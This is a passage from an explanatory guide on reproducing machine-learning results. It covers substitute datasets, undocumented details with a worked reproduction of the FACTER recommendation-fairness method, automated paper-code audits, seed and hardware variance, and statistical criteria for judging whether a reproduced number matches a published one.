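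Imprecise reading of the plot did not cause the discrepancy, which remained when the points were extracted more precisely. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, used software that reads coordinates directly from a PDF, usually to three or four significant figures. They extracted 115 points from a Chinchilla figure and got an interval 0.045 wide, compared with the published 0.001. The software works only on figures saved as drawing instructions. A person clicking on points in an ordinary image gets two or three significant figures.

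The correction strengthened the paper's main advice, because the third method now agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice remained valid under variations of the original analysis. But other researchers had used the faulty constants in their own calculations. Besiroglu and colleagues list several cases, including work by their own organisation, Epoch AI.

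Values recovered from a plot can be used to check only the steps that come after them. If a bug had corrupted the training runs, the points in the plot would contain the same error, and refitting the formula would not reveal it.

### Using a substitute dataset

The Darmstadt team had no figure to fall back on and no way to rebuild five private datasets, so it collected its own. Fomichev, Maass and colleagues (2019), in *Perils of Zero-Interaction Security in the Internet of Things*, report the results. They reimplemented all five schemes, checking their reading of each paper with its authors, and recorded sound, light, air pressure, wireless signals and other data in three settings:

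- Two cars with six devices each, on a three-hour drive close together.
- Three offices with eight devices each, for a week.
- The same kind of offices for eight hours, with a mixture of fixed devices and phones, watches and laptops that people carried around.

A scheme fails if it accepts a device from the next office or rejects one from its own. Making it stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so Fomichev and colleagues reported the equal error rate, the value at which the two error rates are the same. This ranged from 0.6% to 52.8% across schemes, settings and configurations. A scheme that compares background sound had an error rate of 0.2% in its original paper. On the new data, its best rates were 0.6% in the cars, 9.8% in the offices and 15.7% with mobile devices. Four of the five schemes did significantly worse than in their original papers.

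The original numbers may still be right. Fomichev and colleagues deliberately made the test hard, with rival devices always close by and devices in the same room further apart. They write that they could not replicate the published results without the original data. Their data show that the schemes are less dependable in everyday conditions than readers would expect from the published figures. The data also let readers compare the five schemes with one another, which was not possible from the original papers because each used different data.

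A substitute can also require new settings. The sound-based scheme ignores recordings below 40 decibels. With phones and watches, this rule discarded at least 75% of the comparisons unless something loud was happening, so Fomichev and colleagues lowered the threshold for those devices. Had they kept the original threshold, their results would have depended more on whether it suited the new microphones than on whether the method worked.

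The data also took a lot of work to collect and process. The team had to repeat the car recordings because engine noise had drowned out everything else, and processing the final 239 gigabytes took over 300,000 processor-hours. The team could not release the audio from the cars or the week in the offices for privacy reasons, so anyone who wants to check those results will have to record and process their own.

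Borrowing an existing dataset takes much less effort, but the substitute may differ from the original in more than one way. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* presents CommonCatalog, a set of openly licensed images, as an alternative to LAION. Its license terms allow the images themselves to be distributed, which solves the problem of dead links. But openly licensed images rarely come with the captions that an image generator needs for training, so switching to them means changing the captions too. If the result then differs, either change could be responsible. Running the baseline on the substitute is again the minimum. If the method beats the baseline there, its advantage is at least not limited to one dataset.

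The same logic applies when a language model used in the paper has been retired. If the authors released the examples it wrote, the reproducer can use them as they are. If the model graded answers, the reproducer needs a new grader and should first test it on the answers the authors released. Any gap between the new grades and the published ones gives a rough idea of how much of a later difference comes from the grader. The new model should then grade both the method and the baseline, because win rates from different graders are not comparable.

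### Leaving the experiment out

Some claims are about a particular dataset, for example that a program predicts complications among one hospital's patients. No other dataset can test such a claim, so if the hospital refuses access, the reproducer can only drop the experiment and list the claim as untested. Calling it a failed reproduction would suggest that someone had tried the method and got a different result.

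How much a missing dataset matters depends on the field. McDermott and colleagues found that about 83% of computer-vision papers used more than one dataset, so a reproducer can usually drop one and still test the method on another. Only about 19% of the health papers did, so most of them cannot be reproduced at all without their one dataset.

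## Details missing from the paper and its code

Even with the original data, a reproducer has to know exactly what the authors did with them. The missing details are often small, such as something the authors thought too obvious to write down, or a step that is in the code but not in the text. But a wrong guess about one of them can change a result by more than the paper's claimed improvement.

### How one missing detail changes a number

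Suppose the bird paper reports "accuracy" without defining it. The 4,000 easy test photographs show 10 common species, and the 1,000 hard ones show 40 rare species. Method A correctly identifies 91% of the common birds and 57.5% of the rare ones. Counting every photograph equally gives the published 84.3%. Counting every species equally, as researchers often do when some categories are much larger than others, gives (10 × 91% + 40 × 57.5%) / 50, or 64.2%. Someone reproducing the result who guessed the second definition would report accuracy about 20 points too low, even if their program gave the same answers as the original.

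Other gaps leave similar choices:

| Missing detail | Two plausible readings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen value | A batch of 32 photographs in total, or 32 on each of eight processors | Each correction uses 32 or 256 photographs, so the same learning rate behaves differently |
| Search range | A wide range, or a narrow one based on earlier, unreported trials | The narrow search finds a good setting sooner and hides part of the tuning budget |
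| Stopping rule | Keep the program from the last pass through the data, or from the pass with the best validation score | The last pass scores lower if training went on too long |
| Preprocessing | Shrink the whole photograph, or crop its centre | Cropping enlarges some birds and cuts off others |
| Number of runs | One seed, or the average of five | A single run of A could score anywhere from 83.6% to 84.9% |
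| Figure printed | The mean, or the best run | 84.3% or 84.9% |

If the published score had been that of the best run, a reproducer who got the same five results and averaged them would seem to fall 0.6 points short, which is half of A's lead over B. The prompt format can also affect a language model's results, as it did for 2 of 12 models in the min-p dispute.

Released code supplies many of these missing details, but it can also contradict the text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, includes an example from a neuroscience paper. The paper's text describes 1,000 random repetitions of a test, but an AI reviewer found that the code ran 68 fixed splits, one per brain region. The text also mentions nine predictors, while the code uses seven. Rerunning the code would repeat the 68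 splits without revealing the discrepancy, and reimplementing the method from the text would produce a different experiment.

### FACTER, a method for fairer recommendations

*FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) considers a language model that recommends films to users, given their viewing history, gender, age and occupation. The paper calls the recommendations fair if they stay much the same when only the demographic details change. FACTER changes the prompt and does not retrain the model, so it can also be used with commercial models that outsiders can't modify.

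The method gives each recommendation a score:

S = d + λΔ

Here d measures how far the recommended film is in meaning from one the user actually went on to watch. Δ is the largest distance between this recommendation and those given to users with similar histories but different demographics, and λ, set to 0.7, controls how much Δ counts. An encoder, a separate program that turns text into lists of numbers, supplies the distances. FACTER then works in four steps:

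1. Score the recommendations for one set of users, and set a threshold Q so that 90% of the scores fall below it.
2. For each later recommendation, record a violation if S is above Q.
3. If the same pairing of a demographic group and a film feature appears at least three times among the last 50 violations, add an instruction to the prompt, such as one to avoid recommending romances to women.
4. After each violation, replace Q with 0.95Q + 0.05S.

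The *FACTER* abstract reports up to 95.5% fewer violations with strong accuracy. That figure matches the MovieLens result, where violations fell from 112 to 5.

In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method, consulting the released code and writing to the original authors. They tested four claims: that FACTER reduces violations, that it reduces accuracy only slightly, that it works on datasets with many ratings per film and on those with few, and that it works with different language models. They would count a claim as reproduced if the effect had the same direction and a comparable size, but they set no numerical tolerance.

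The ML Reproducibility Challenge accepted a second study of FACTER in 2026, by Belkina, Antonica and colleagues. Clara Rus co-authored both studies, so the two teams were not fully independent. Teams that share a member are more likely to fill in a missing detail the same way, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence.

### Where the FACTER paper, code and results disagreed

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues list the mismatches they found and how they resolved each one. The main ones were:

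| Detail | Paper | Released code | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the threshold moves | Falls, stays fixed or adapts, depending on the passage | Rises after each violation | As in the code |
| Films that count as correct | One per user | One per user | The user's next ten |
| Matching a generated title to the catalogue | Not mentioned | Similarity of at least 0.65 | As in the code |
| SNSR, the gap between demographic groups | Compares the model's internal weights | Compares the groups' average recommendations | As in the code |
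| Smallest group included in SNSR | Not mentioned | 30 users | As in the code |
| Which users count as similar | Two limits, one with no value given | One limit | As in the code |

The paper and the code both specify one correct film per user, but the published results rule this out. The results are given as Recall@10, which is the share of the correct films that appear among the ten recommendations, and NDCG@10, which gives more credit for correct films near the top of the list and divides the total by the best possible score. With one correct film, recall is 1 for a hit anywhere in the list, while NDCG is 1 only for a hit in first place and lower for the rest. Average NDCG therefore can't exceed average recall, yet the published baseline has an NDCG of 0.458 and a recall of 0.402.

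With several correct films, NDCG can be higher than recall. If there are ten correct films and the list has two of them, in first and second place, recall is 0.2 and NDCG is about 0.36. The original authors told the team that using several correct films per user was consistent with their study. The team still did not know which films to include, so it used the next ten.

The rule about group size also had a large effect. Combining 2 genders, 7 age bands and 21 occupations gives 294 groups. The second dataset, film and television reviews from Amazon, had 1,125 test cases, or fewer than four per group on average. No Amazon group reached 30 cases, so the team could not calculate SNSR for the combined groups. On MovieLens, only two groups reached 30, so the SNSR value compares just those two.

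For the Amazon data, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues report that the original study used review titles as film titles. A review's title may not name the film, so they took the film titles from another source. The first version of Fayyazi and colleagues' paper names paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 as its encoder, but the reproduction used one fine-tuned to find films. The team describes that encoder as coming from the original study, so they may have missed the mismatch. Changing the encoder changes every distance, so a cut-off such as 0.65 may no longer mean the same thing.

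The team chose the rising threshold partly because it gave results closest to the original. This is a sensible way to infer what the authors did, but it makes a similar fall in violations weaker confirmation of the published result.

### What the reproduction found

These are the MovieLens results with Llama 3, an open language model. SNSR and CFR both measure unfairness, so lower values are better. CFR is the average distance between a user's recommendations before and after changing the user's demographic details.

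| Measure | Original, without → with FACTER | Reproduction, without → with FACTER |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 | 0.458 → 0.445 | 0.035 → 0.029 |
| Recall@10 | 0.402 → 0.389 | 0.031 → 0.026 |
| SNSR | 0.083 → 0.041 | 0.037 → 0.032 |
| CFR | 0.742 → 0.591 | 0.667 → 0.702 |
| Violations | 112 → 5 | 42.7 → 35.3 (fixed threshold) |

The claim about accuracy did not reproduce. FACTER's NDCG was 17% below the baseline's, compared with 3% in the original. The low scores make this comparison less informative, since a recall of 0.031 with ten correct films per user means about one hit for every three users.

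Miró López-Feliu and colleagues think the unspecified set of correct films explains part of the gap, since a broader set would raise the scores. This explanation fits NDCG better than recall, because recall is divided by the number of correct films. If every user had 25 or more, ten perfect recommendations would give a recall of at most 0.40, below the published 0.402. A very broad set therefore can't explain both numbers, at least under the usual formula. Unmatched titles don't explain much either. About a quarter of the baseline's titles matched nothing in the catalogue, and if those had been correct as often as the rest, its scores would have risen by about a third, while the gap in NDCG is thirteenfold.

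The team used the published hyperparameters without searching for new ones, so tuning for each dataset might or might not help. But poor tuning of FACTER can't explain the accuracy gap, because the baseline uses none of FACTER's own settings and fell just as far short. The cause is more likely an error in one of the studies or something both methods share, such as the set of correct films, the prompt or the model's temperature, which the team set to 0.7 as a guess.

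The number of violations depends on the threshold. With the rising threshold, FACTER ended with 9.0 violations on MovieLens and 3.0 on Amazon. A violation happens only when a recommendation's score, S, is above the threshold, Q, so every violation raises Q. If Q is 1.20 and a recommendation scores 1.50, the new threshold is 1.215. Later violations therefore become rarer even if the recommendations stay just as unfair.

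It was unclear which threshold the original study had used for its violation counts. Under the original, fixed threshold, violations fell from 42.7 to 35.3 on MovieLens, with a standard deviation of about 6 across three seeds, but rose from 107.7 to 110.7 on Amazon. CFR got worse on both datasets. The reproduction therefore gives little support to the claim that FACTER makes recommendations fairer.

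Miró López-Feliu and colleagues see partial support for the claims about different datasets and language models, because the pattern was similar across both datasets and all three models they tried. But the similarity was mainly in the low violation count under the rising threshold. Under the fixed threshold, violations rose from 45.3 to 60.0 with Llama 2 and barely changed with Mistral.

The reproduction team could not test whether FACTER beats UP5, the main rival in the original paper. UP5 needs a trained model that its authors had not released, and training a new one would have exceeded the team's budget. The public code also lacked required changes to a standard software library, so UP5 would not have run even with the model. UP5's authors did not reply to the team, and a public request for the code went unanswered. The team included UP5's published scores for reference but drew no conclusions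 from them.

### Comparing FACTER with a fixed prompt

The original baseline had no fairness instructions, so FACTER's gains could have come from its violation-tracking or from the two general instructions in its prompt, to rely on viewing history and not to reinforce stereotypes. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues added a second baseline with only these fixed instructions.

Because accuracy was so low, they also compared the methods on an easier task. The model had to rank 40 films, including the ten correct ones. On MovieLens, the results were:

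| Method | NDCG@10 | SNSR | CFR | Violations (fixed threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness instructions | 0.466 | 0.026 | 0.533 | 61.3 |
| Fixed instructions | 0.456 | 0.024 | 0.534 | 55.7 |
| FACTER | 0.438 | 0.024 | 0.553 | 60.3 |

The NDCG scores look similar to the original ones, but a random ordering of the 40 films would already score about 0.25. The team rightly treats this as a separate experiment that cannot support the original accuracy claim.

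FACTER did no better than the fixed instructions here, and results on Amazon were also close. FACTER's strongest result came from the original task on MovieLens, when the team compared age groups alone. SNSR fell from 0.143 without instructions to 0.104 with the fixed ones and 0.088 with FACTER. Even there, the fixed instructions account for most of the improvement, and they did better than FACTER when the team compared occupations.

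The team also found that the average Δ among violations rose from 0.872 to 1.283 over three passes through the ranking task, and took this as a sign that the added instructions were failing. But as the threshold rises, milder violations stop counting, so the average of the rest goes up anyway. Combining the team's figures for violations and non-violations gives an average Δ over all recommendations of about 0.021 in the first pass and 0.019 in the third, so the added instructions seem to have made almost no difference.

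### How common reporting gaps are

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues looked for such gaps in 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). Their system, AuditOwl, uses a language model to compare a paper's claims with its code, then tries to refute each problem it finds. About half of the remaining findings come with a check a person can run.

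Of the 100 papers, 87 had released code. AuditOwl found 609 discrepancies in them, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper and the code. It found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers.

Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged two wrong and another ten trivial, so false alarms seem rare. The check did not measure how many problems AuditOwl missed, so the true number of discrepancies could be well above 609. AuditOwl may also have overlooked code that was there, in which case 8% is too low.

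*SciCoQA* (2026) is a dataset for testing whether software can find mismatches between a paper and its code. It defines three types, and FACTER has an example of each:

- The code does something different from the paper. FACTER's two definitions of SNSR are an example.
- The paper omits an important part of the code, such as the rule for matching titles to the catalogue.
- The code omits a step in the paper, such as the second limit on which users count as similar.

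The definition excludes bugs and any default hyperparameters that differ from the paper's, if the user can set the right values. A reproducer still needs to check the defaults, because running the code with them will produce the wrong experiment. Comparing the paper with the code would not have revealed FACTER's most serious gap, because both describe one correct film per user. The team found the gap by checking whether the published numbers were possible.

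According to *SciCoQA*, mismatches can arise when different people write the paper and the code, when the authors simplify the text for readability, or when they change the code or experiments without updating the paper.

*ReproRepo* (2026) uses problems that people have reported as GitHub issues, which are public notes attached to a code repository. An AI agent audits the repository without seeing the issues. It must give evidence for each problem, name the affected results and state whether the problem prevents reproduction. A second model then compares the agent's findings with the hidden issues by symptom, trigger and cause.

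The method tests whether agents find problems that users ran into, but issues record only some of those problems. Little-used code gets few reports, and many people give up without writing one. A finding that matches no issue may therefore be a false alarm or a real problem that nobody has reported.

### What to ask the original authors

Authors can often answer in one line a question that would take a reproducer a week of experiments to settle. Raff succeeded far more often when a paper's authors replied, although authors with well-organised work may also be more likely to reply.

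Specific questions are easier to answer. "Could you clarify the evaluation?" asks the authors to write an essay, whereas "Did each user's correct films include only the next ten, or all later ones?" takes a few words. For a single target result, the most useful requests are usually:

- The exact command, configuration file and version of the code that produced the number.
- The number of runs, and whether the paper prints their mean or the best one.
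- The rule for stopping training, and which data the authors used to apply it.
- The complete prompt, if the experiment uses a language model.
- The program's raw answers to the test items, so that the reproducer can recalculate the metric.
- Any errors the authors have found since publication.

The authors' raw answers are especially useful because the reproducer can run their own scoring code on them. If the code gives the published number, the difference lies in how the two programs produced their answers. If it doesn't, the two teams are scoring differently. In the FACTER study, the recommendation lists together with the correct films for each user would have settled the question about targets.

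Asking in a public GitHub issue lets people who try to reproduce the paper later see the answer. A private email may be better for a suspected error, since it gives the authors a chance to explain before anyone else reads about it.

Help from the authors also makes a reproduction less independent. If the reproducer uses their script, any bugs in it carry over, as in a rerun. The authors may also misremember a setting, or suggest changes until the reproducer gets the published number. A reproduction that succeeds only after ten emails shows that the result can be obtained with the authors' help, but not that the paper contains enough information.

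To limit this, a reproducer can finish and save a first attempt based only on the paper and the released code before writing to the authors, then make the changes they suggest and report both results. Asking the authors what they did is also safer than asking how to improve a score. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues credit the FACTER authors with resolving several questions of method, but do not give separate results from before and after the correspondence.

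A conference can make such exchanges routine. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a process in which authors fill in a checklist that links each figure and table in the main text to the code that produces it. An AI agent checks the code and drafts questions, and human reviewers decide which ones to send. The authors reply or repair the code, and the agent checks it again. This happens while the authors still remember the details, and others can later use the repaired code without contacting them.

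### Reporting the reproducer's own guesses

A reproduction has reporting gaps too if its authors don't record how they filled the original ones. The simplest remedy is a table with the source of each decision. For the FACTER reproduction, part of it would look like this:

| Decision | Choice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on Δ | 0.7 | Paper |
| Similarity needed to match a title | 0.65 | Released code |
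| More than one correct film per user | Yes | Published results and the authors' reply |
| Which films are correct | The next ten | Guess |
| Temperature of the language model | 0.7 | Guess |

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues give nearly all of this information, so a reader can work out which explanations for the accuracy gap are plausible. But their report has inconsistencies of its own. They write in the main text that FACTER's added instructions on MovieLens could use both titles and genres, but in an appendix that they used only titles. They also say they followed the original paper's definitions over the code's unless its authors advised otherwise, yet they used the code's definition of SNSR so that their figures would be comparable with the published ones.

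For each guess, the reproducer should try the plausible alternatives where this takes little compute. Changing how a result is scored usually takes the least. In the FACTER reproduction, the baseline's recommendations don't depend on which films count as correct, so saved lists could be scored against the next five, ten or twenty films in minutes, with no new calls to the language model. The reproduction gives results for only one choice.

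Testing alternatives takes more compute when they need new training runs. Five gaps with two plausible options each give 32 combinations. Changing one option at a time takes six runs, including the starting configuration, and shows which guesses matter most, though it can miss effects that appear only when two options change together. The reproducer should report all of these results, because showing only the combination closest to the published number would be another way of tuning towards it.

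When part of the original code is missing, a team can make an informed guess based on other people's code. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCal"* studies a method for making face recognition fairer. Only part of the original code was available, so the team based the missing step, which turns face images into lists of numbers, on existing repositories. A report on such a reproduction should name the repository and version, because the borrowed step is now part of the experiment.

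The report should also state the tuning budget for each method, even if it was zero, and account for every run. The FACTER team logged 29 runs, totaling 136 hours, for 24 planned experiments. It explained that some runs had crashed and later ones had resumed from saved results. Without that explanation, a reader could reasonably wonder whether the team had repeated five experiments because it disliked the first results.

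## Measuring the gap between reported and reproduced numbers

A reproducer rarely gets exactly the published number, even after settling every missing detail. Suppose you train method A from the bird paper with three seeds and get 82.9%, 83.5% and 84.1%. The mean is 83.5% and the standard deviation is 0.6 points, while the paper reports 84.3%. Whether the 0.8-point gap is large depends on how much A's score varies when nothing important has changed, and on how the authors arrived at their number.

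### Where run-to-run variation comes from

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the main sources separately on five tasks, including classifying small images and judging whether film reviews were positive. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing one random choice and holding the others fixed. They also repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods. The results were roughly as follows:

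- Which examples went into the training and test sets mattered most.
- The network's random starting state generally caused less than half as much variance as the choice of data.
- The order in which the program saw the training examples mattered about as much as the starting state.
- Luck in the hyperparameter search also mattered about as much as the starting state, even with a budget of 200 trials per search.

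These variances can't simply be added up, because the sources interact.

The limited size of the test set explains most of the effect of the data. If a program is right with probability p on each of n test items, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which came close to the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues observed. For the 5,000 bird photographs, it is about 0.5 points. If both teams test on the same photographs, this sampling error hardly affects the gap between their results, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. If the authors never published their split and the reproducer drew a new one, each score has a separate sampling error of about 0.5 points.

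Error bars often leave out some of these sources of variation. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds, but according to its appendix, the seed never reached the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The true spread is probably larger. Other papers print an error bar that reflects only the number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with new seeds and an otherwise identical recipe, and the scores varied about twice as much as that kind of error bar would suggest.

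Seed noise can reverse a finding. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines methods in which a language model learns from its own answers. One method, based on majority votes, changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds. The reversal remained when the researchers scored every seed on the same 175 problems. Another method, STaR, gained 5.6 to 6.9 points with all three seeds. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the original seed's score differed from the average of two later ones by at most 0.15 points, while the effect under study was 4 to 5 points, so a single run would have been enough.

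Bouthillier and colleagues fixed the random seeds but still got different results with different GPU models and PyTorch versions. On one of their five tasks, the results varied even on the same machine with the same software.

### Small benchmarks and rounding errors in language models

Sampling makes an existing language model's scores vary between runs, even though testing it involves no training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each on sets of maths problems. One set, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

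"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds for nine models, but these figures may be the differences between the best and worst runs. Later in the paper, the same models have standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME'24 and 0.2 to 1.4 points on a set of 500 problems. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs for test sets as small as AIME'24.

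Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of this is probably seed noise. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, ten-run averages from five identical clusters would differ by about 4.4 points from best to worst.

Evaluation software also affects scores, because packages differ in how they format the question and find the final answer in the model's text. The paper's text describes the effect as small, at 1 to 2 points, but in its table one model scored 26.6% with both packages tested and another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. With three seeds per package, chance could explain much of that 4.5-point difference.

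Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, removes the randomness of sampling, but repeated runs often still produce different text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Computers round their numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the type and number of processors and on how many questions they handle at once. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable (46.65% and 46.64% in one of the paper's examples), it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

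They tested each model in 12 hardware setups. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across those setups, using a common 16-bit number format (BF16) and a more precise 32-bit one (FP32):

| Model | Test | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 points | 0 |
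| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 points | 0 |

The first model reasons at length before answering, which gives rounding errors more chances to change the text. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who runs greedy decoding only once, although FP32 doubles the memory and time needed. As a compromise, they suggest storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

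The alternative is to let the model sample its answers and average many runs. With 16 runs per setup, the first model's average on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across setups of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mostly to limited precision. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points for single runs of the same model, so averages of 16 runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.6. So when a model samples its answers, moving to other hardware may have much the same effect as changing the seed.

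### The standard error of the gap

The standard error of a difference between two means measures how far apart they would typically be by chance. If the authors averaged n₁ runs with standard deviation s₁, and the reproducer averaged n₂ runs with standard deviation s₂, it is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

If both sets of runs have the same standard deviation s, this becomes s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With s = 0.6, the same gap of 0.8 points can be unremarkable or hard to explain by chance:

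| Published 84.3% | Reproduced 83.5% | Gap expected by chance | Standard error | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | Mean of three | 0 | 0.69 | 1.2 standard errors |
| Mean of five | Mean of three | 0 | 0.44 | 1.8 standard errors |
| Best of five | Mean of three | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.2 standard errors more than expected |
| Mean of ten | Mean of ten | 0 | 0.27 | 3.0 standard errors |

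The bird paper's authors had averaged five runs, so the second row applies, but a reader who sees only "84.3%" can't know that.

A common rule treats gaps of more than about two standard errors as unlikely to be chance. The rule assumes that the standard deviation is well known, but three runs give only a rough estimate. Student's t distribution allows for this by raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 4.30 standard errors. Using this distribution, if the original was one ordinary run, a gap of at least 0.8 points would occur by chance about 37% of the time. With ten runs on each side, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

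When the published number comes from one run, a prediction interval answers the question more directly. It is the range in which one new run should fall:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For the three reproduced runs, the 95% prediction interval for a single new run is 83.5 ± 3.0, or 80.5% to 86.5%. If the reproducer knew that the standard deviation was 0.6, the interval would shrink to between 82.1% and 84.9%. Both intervals include 84.3%. A confidence interval for the mean is narrower because it estimates A's long-run average, and a single run can easily fall outside it.

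These calculations assume that scores follow a normal distribution, that the runs are independent, and that both teams' runs vary equally. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the normal distribution fit well on their tasks, but it sometimes fits badly. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) includes a control experiment that disabled randomly chosen parts of a language model. The result was 36% with the original seed but ranged from 0.65% to 28.3% across eight other seeds, with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of about 8 points. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put a sizeable share of results below zero, which is impossible.

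Independence is the assumption that fails most often, because ten runs with ten seeds usually share one data split and one set of tuned hyperparameters. If the average correlation between runs is ρ and each has variance V, the variance of their mean is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

for k runs. The first part shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV, so extra seeds can't average out a lucky split or a lucky search. In the comparison of two ten-run means, the gap was 3.0 standard errors. If the reproducer had to draw a new split, the extra half-point of luck on each side would reduce it to about 1.0. If instead each team tuned A separately, and luck in the search moved each team's score by a typical 0.6 points, the gap would be about 0.9 standard errors.

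Bouthillier and colleagues found that any number of runs that changed only the starting state were at best as informative as two complete repeats with fresh data splits and fresh tuning. Runs that changed everything except the tuned settings were as informative as 2 to 100 complete repeats, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred complete repeats.

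Error bars from cross-validation have a similar problem. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four, so any two training sets share most of their examples. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) checked the usual 95% intervals on over 1,800 datasets, and only 55% of the intervals contained the score measured on separate data. Using the t distribution raised this to 70%. The score on the separate data was also an estimate, which probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

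### When the published number is the best of several

If the published number is the best result from several seeds, it should be higher than the average of a reproduction. For normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.6, that is 0.7 points, close to the whole gap in the bird example. The earlier calculation for the best of many hyperparameter trials works the same way, except that these runs all use the same settings.

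Roth measured this effect on 1,965 datasets using random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees. The scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means that every positive case is ranked above every negative one.

| Seeds tried | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | In the bird example | Measured by Roth, in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.7 points | 0.012 |
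| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 points | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.2 points | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.3 points | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 points | 0.026 |

The measured excess grows almost exactly as the normal distribution predicts. Its size is less certain, since the excess for ten seeds was 0.045 in another of the paper's experiments. In a further test on larger samples, the ten-seed excess fell to 0.007 at 5,000 rows. Logistic regression had no excess, since it gives the same result with every seed.

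This excess is often estimated as √(2 ln K) standard deviations for the best of K runs, but the formula is meant for large K. At K = 5 it gives 1.79, which would predict a gap of 1.1 points in the bird example and make the observed 0.8 look surprisingly small. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) applies the formula to a program that tries dozens of models on each dataset and reports its best test score. Across 382 datasets, the program's median lead over the better of two rivals was 0.10 accuracy points. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between the program and the better rival was smaller than the excess the formula predicts.

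### Why published numbers tend to fall

Published numbers tend to be too high even if nobody picks a lucky seed on purpose. Suppose many teams try a method that averages 83.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Each team trains it once and writes a paper only if the result beats a baseline of 83.1% by at least a point. About one team in six will get 84.1% or more, and their published scores will average 84.4%. Those teams will have reported their results honestly, but reproductions will average about 0.9 points lower.

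*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) argues that this kind of selection inflates many results in computer vision. Its author tried 10,000 seeds, and the best scored nearly two points higher than the worst, a larger difference than the field commonly treats as a significant improvement. Submissions to a large conference together try about as many seeds, and reviewers are more likely to accept those with impressive scores. The claim about inflation is the author's opinion, and the paper did not measure how much selection inflates published results.

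Averaging over seeds reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of programs that learn to play Atari games, points out that researchers often compare many models and keep the one with the highest mean. The highest of many means is also likely to be partly due to luck.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several language models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The OpenRS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the starting model. Over ten seeds on AIME'24, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the starting model. Selection could explain the gap between reported and retested gains, but so could the different software and settings the original teams used. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, about 3.2 standard errors above the starting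 model.

Reproductions also sometimes score higher than the original. This happened more than once in the 255 attempts reported in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, and it can simply mean that the second team tuned or implemented the method better.

### Criteria for a match

Researchers use several rules to decide whether two numbers match, and these rules can give different answers. Suppose both teams ran ten seeds and got means of 84.3% and 83.5%, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.6 for each team.

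| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the published number | Match | 83.5% lies between 75.9% and 92.7% |
| Within 5% of the published number | Match | 83.5% lies between 80.1% and 88.5% |
| Within half a point | No match | The gap is 0.8 points |
| Overlapping 95% confidence intervals | Match, barely | 83.87% to 84.73%, and 83.07% to 83.93% |
| No significant difference at the 5% level | No match | The gap is 3.0 standard errors |
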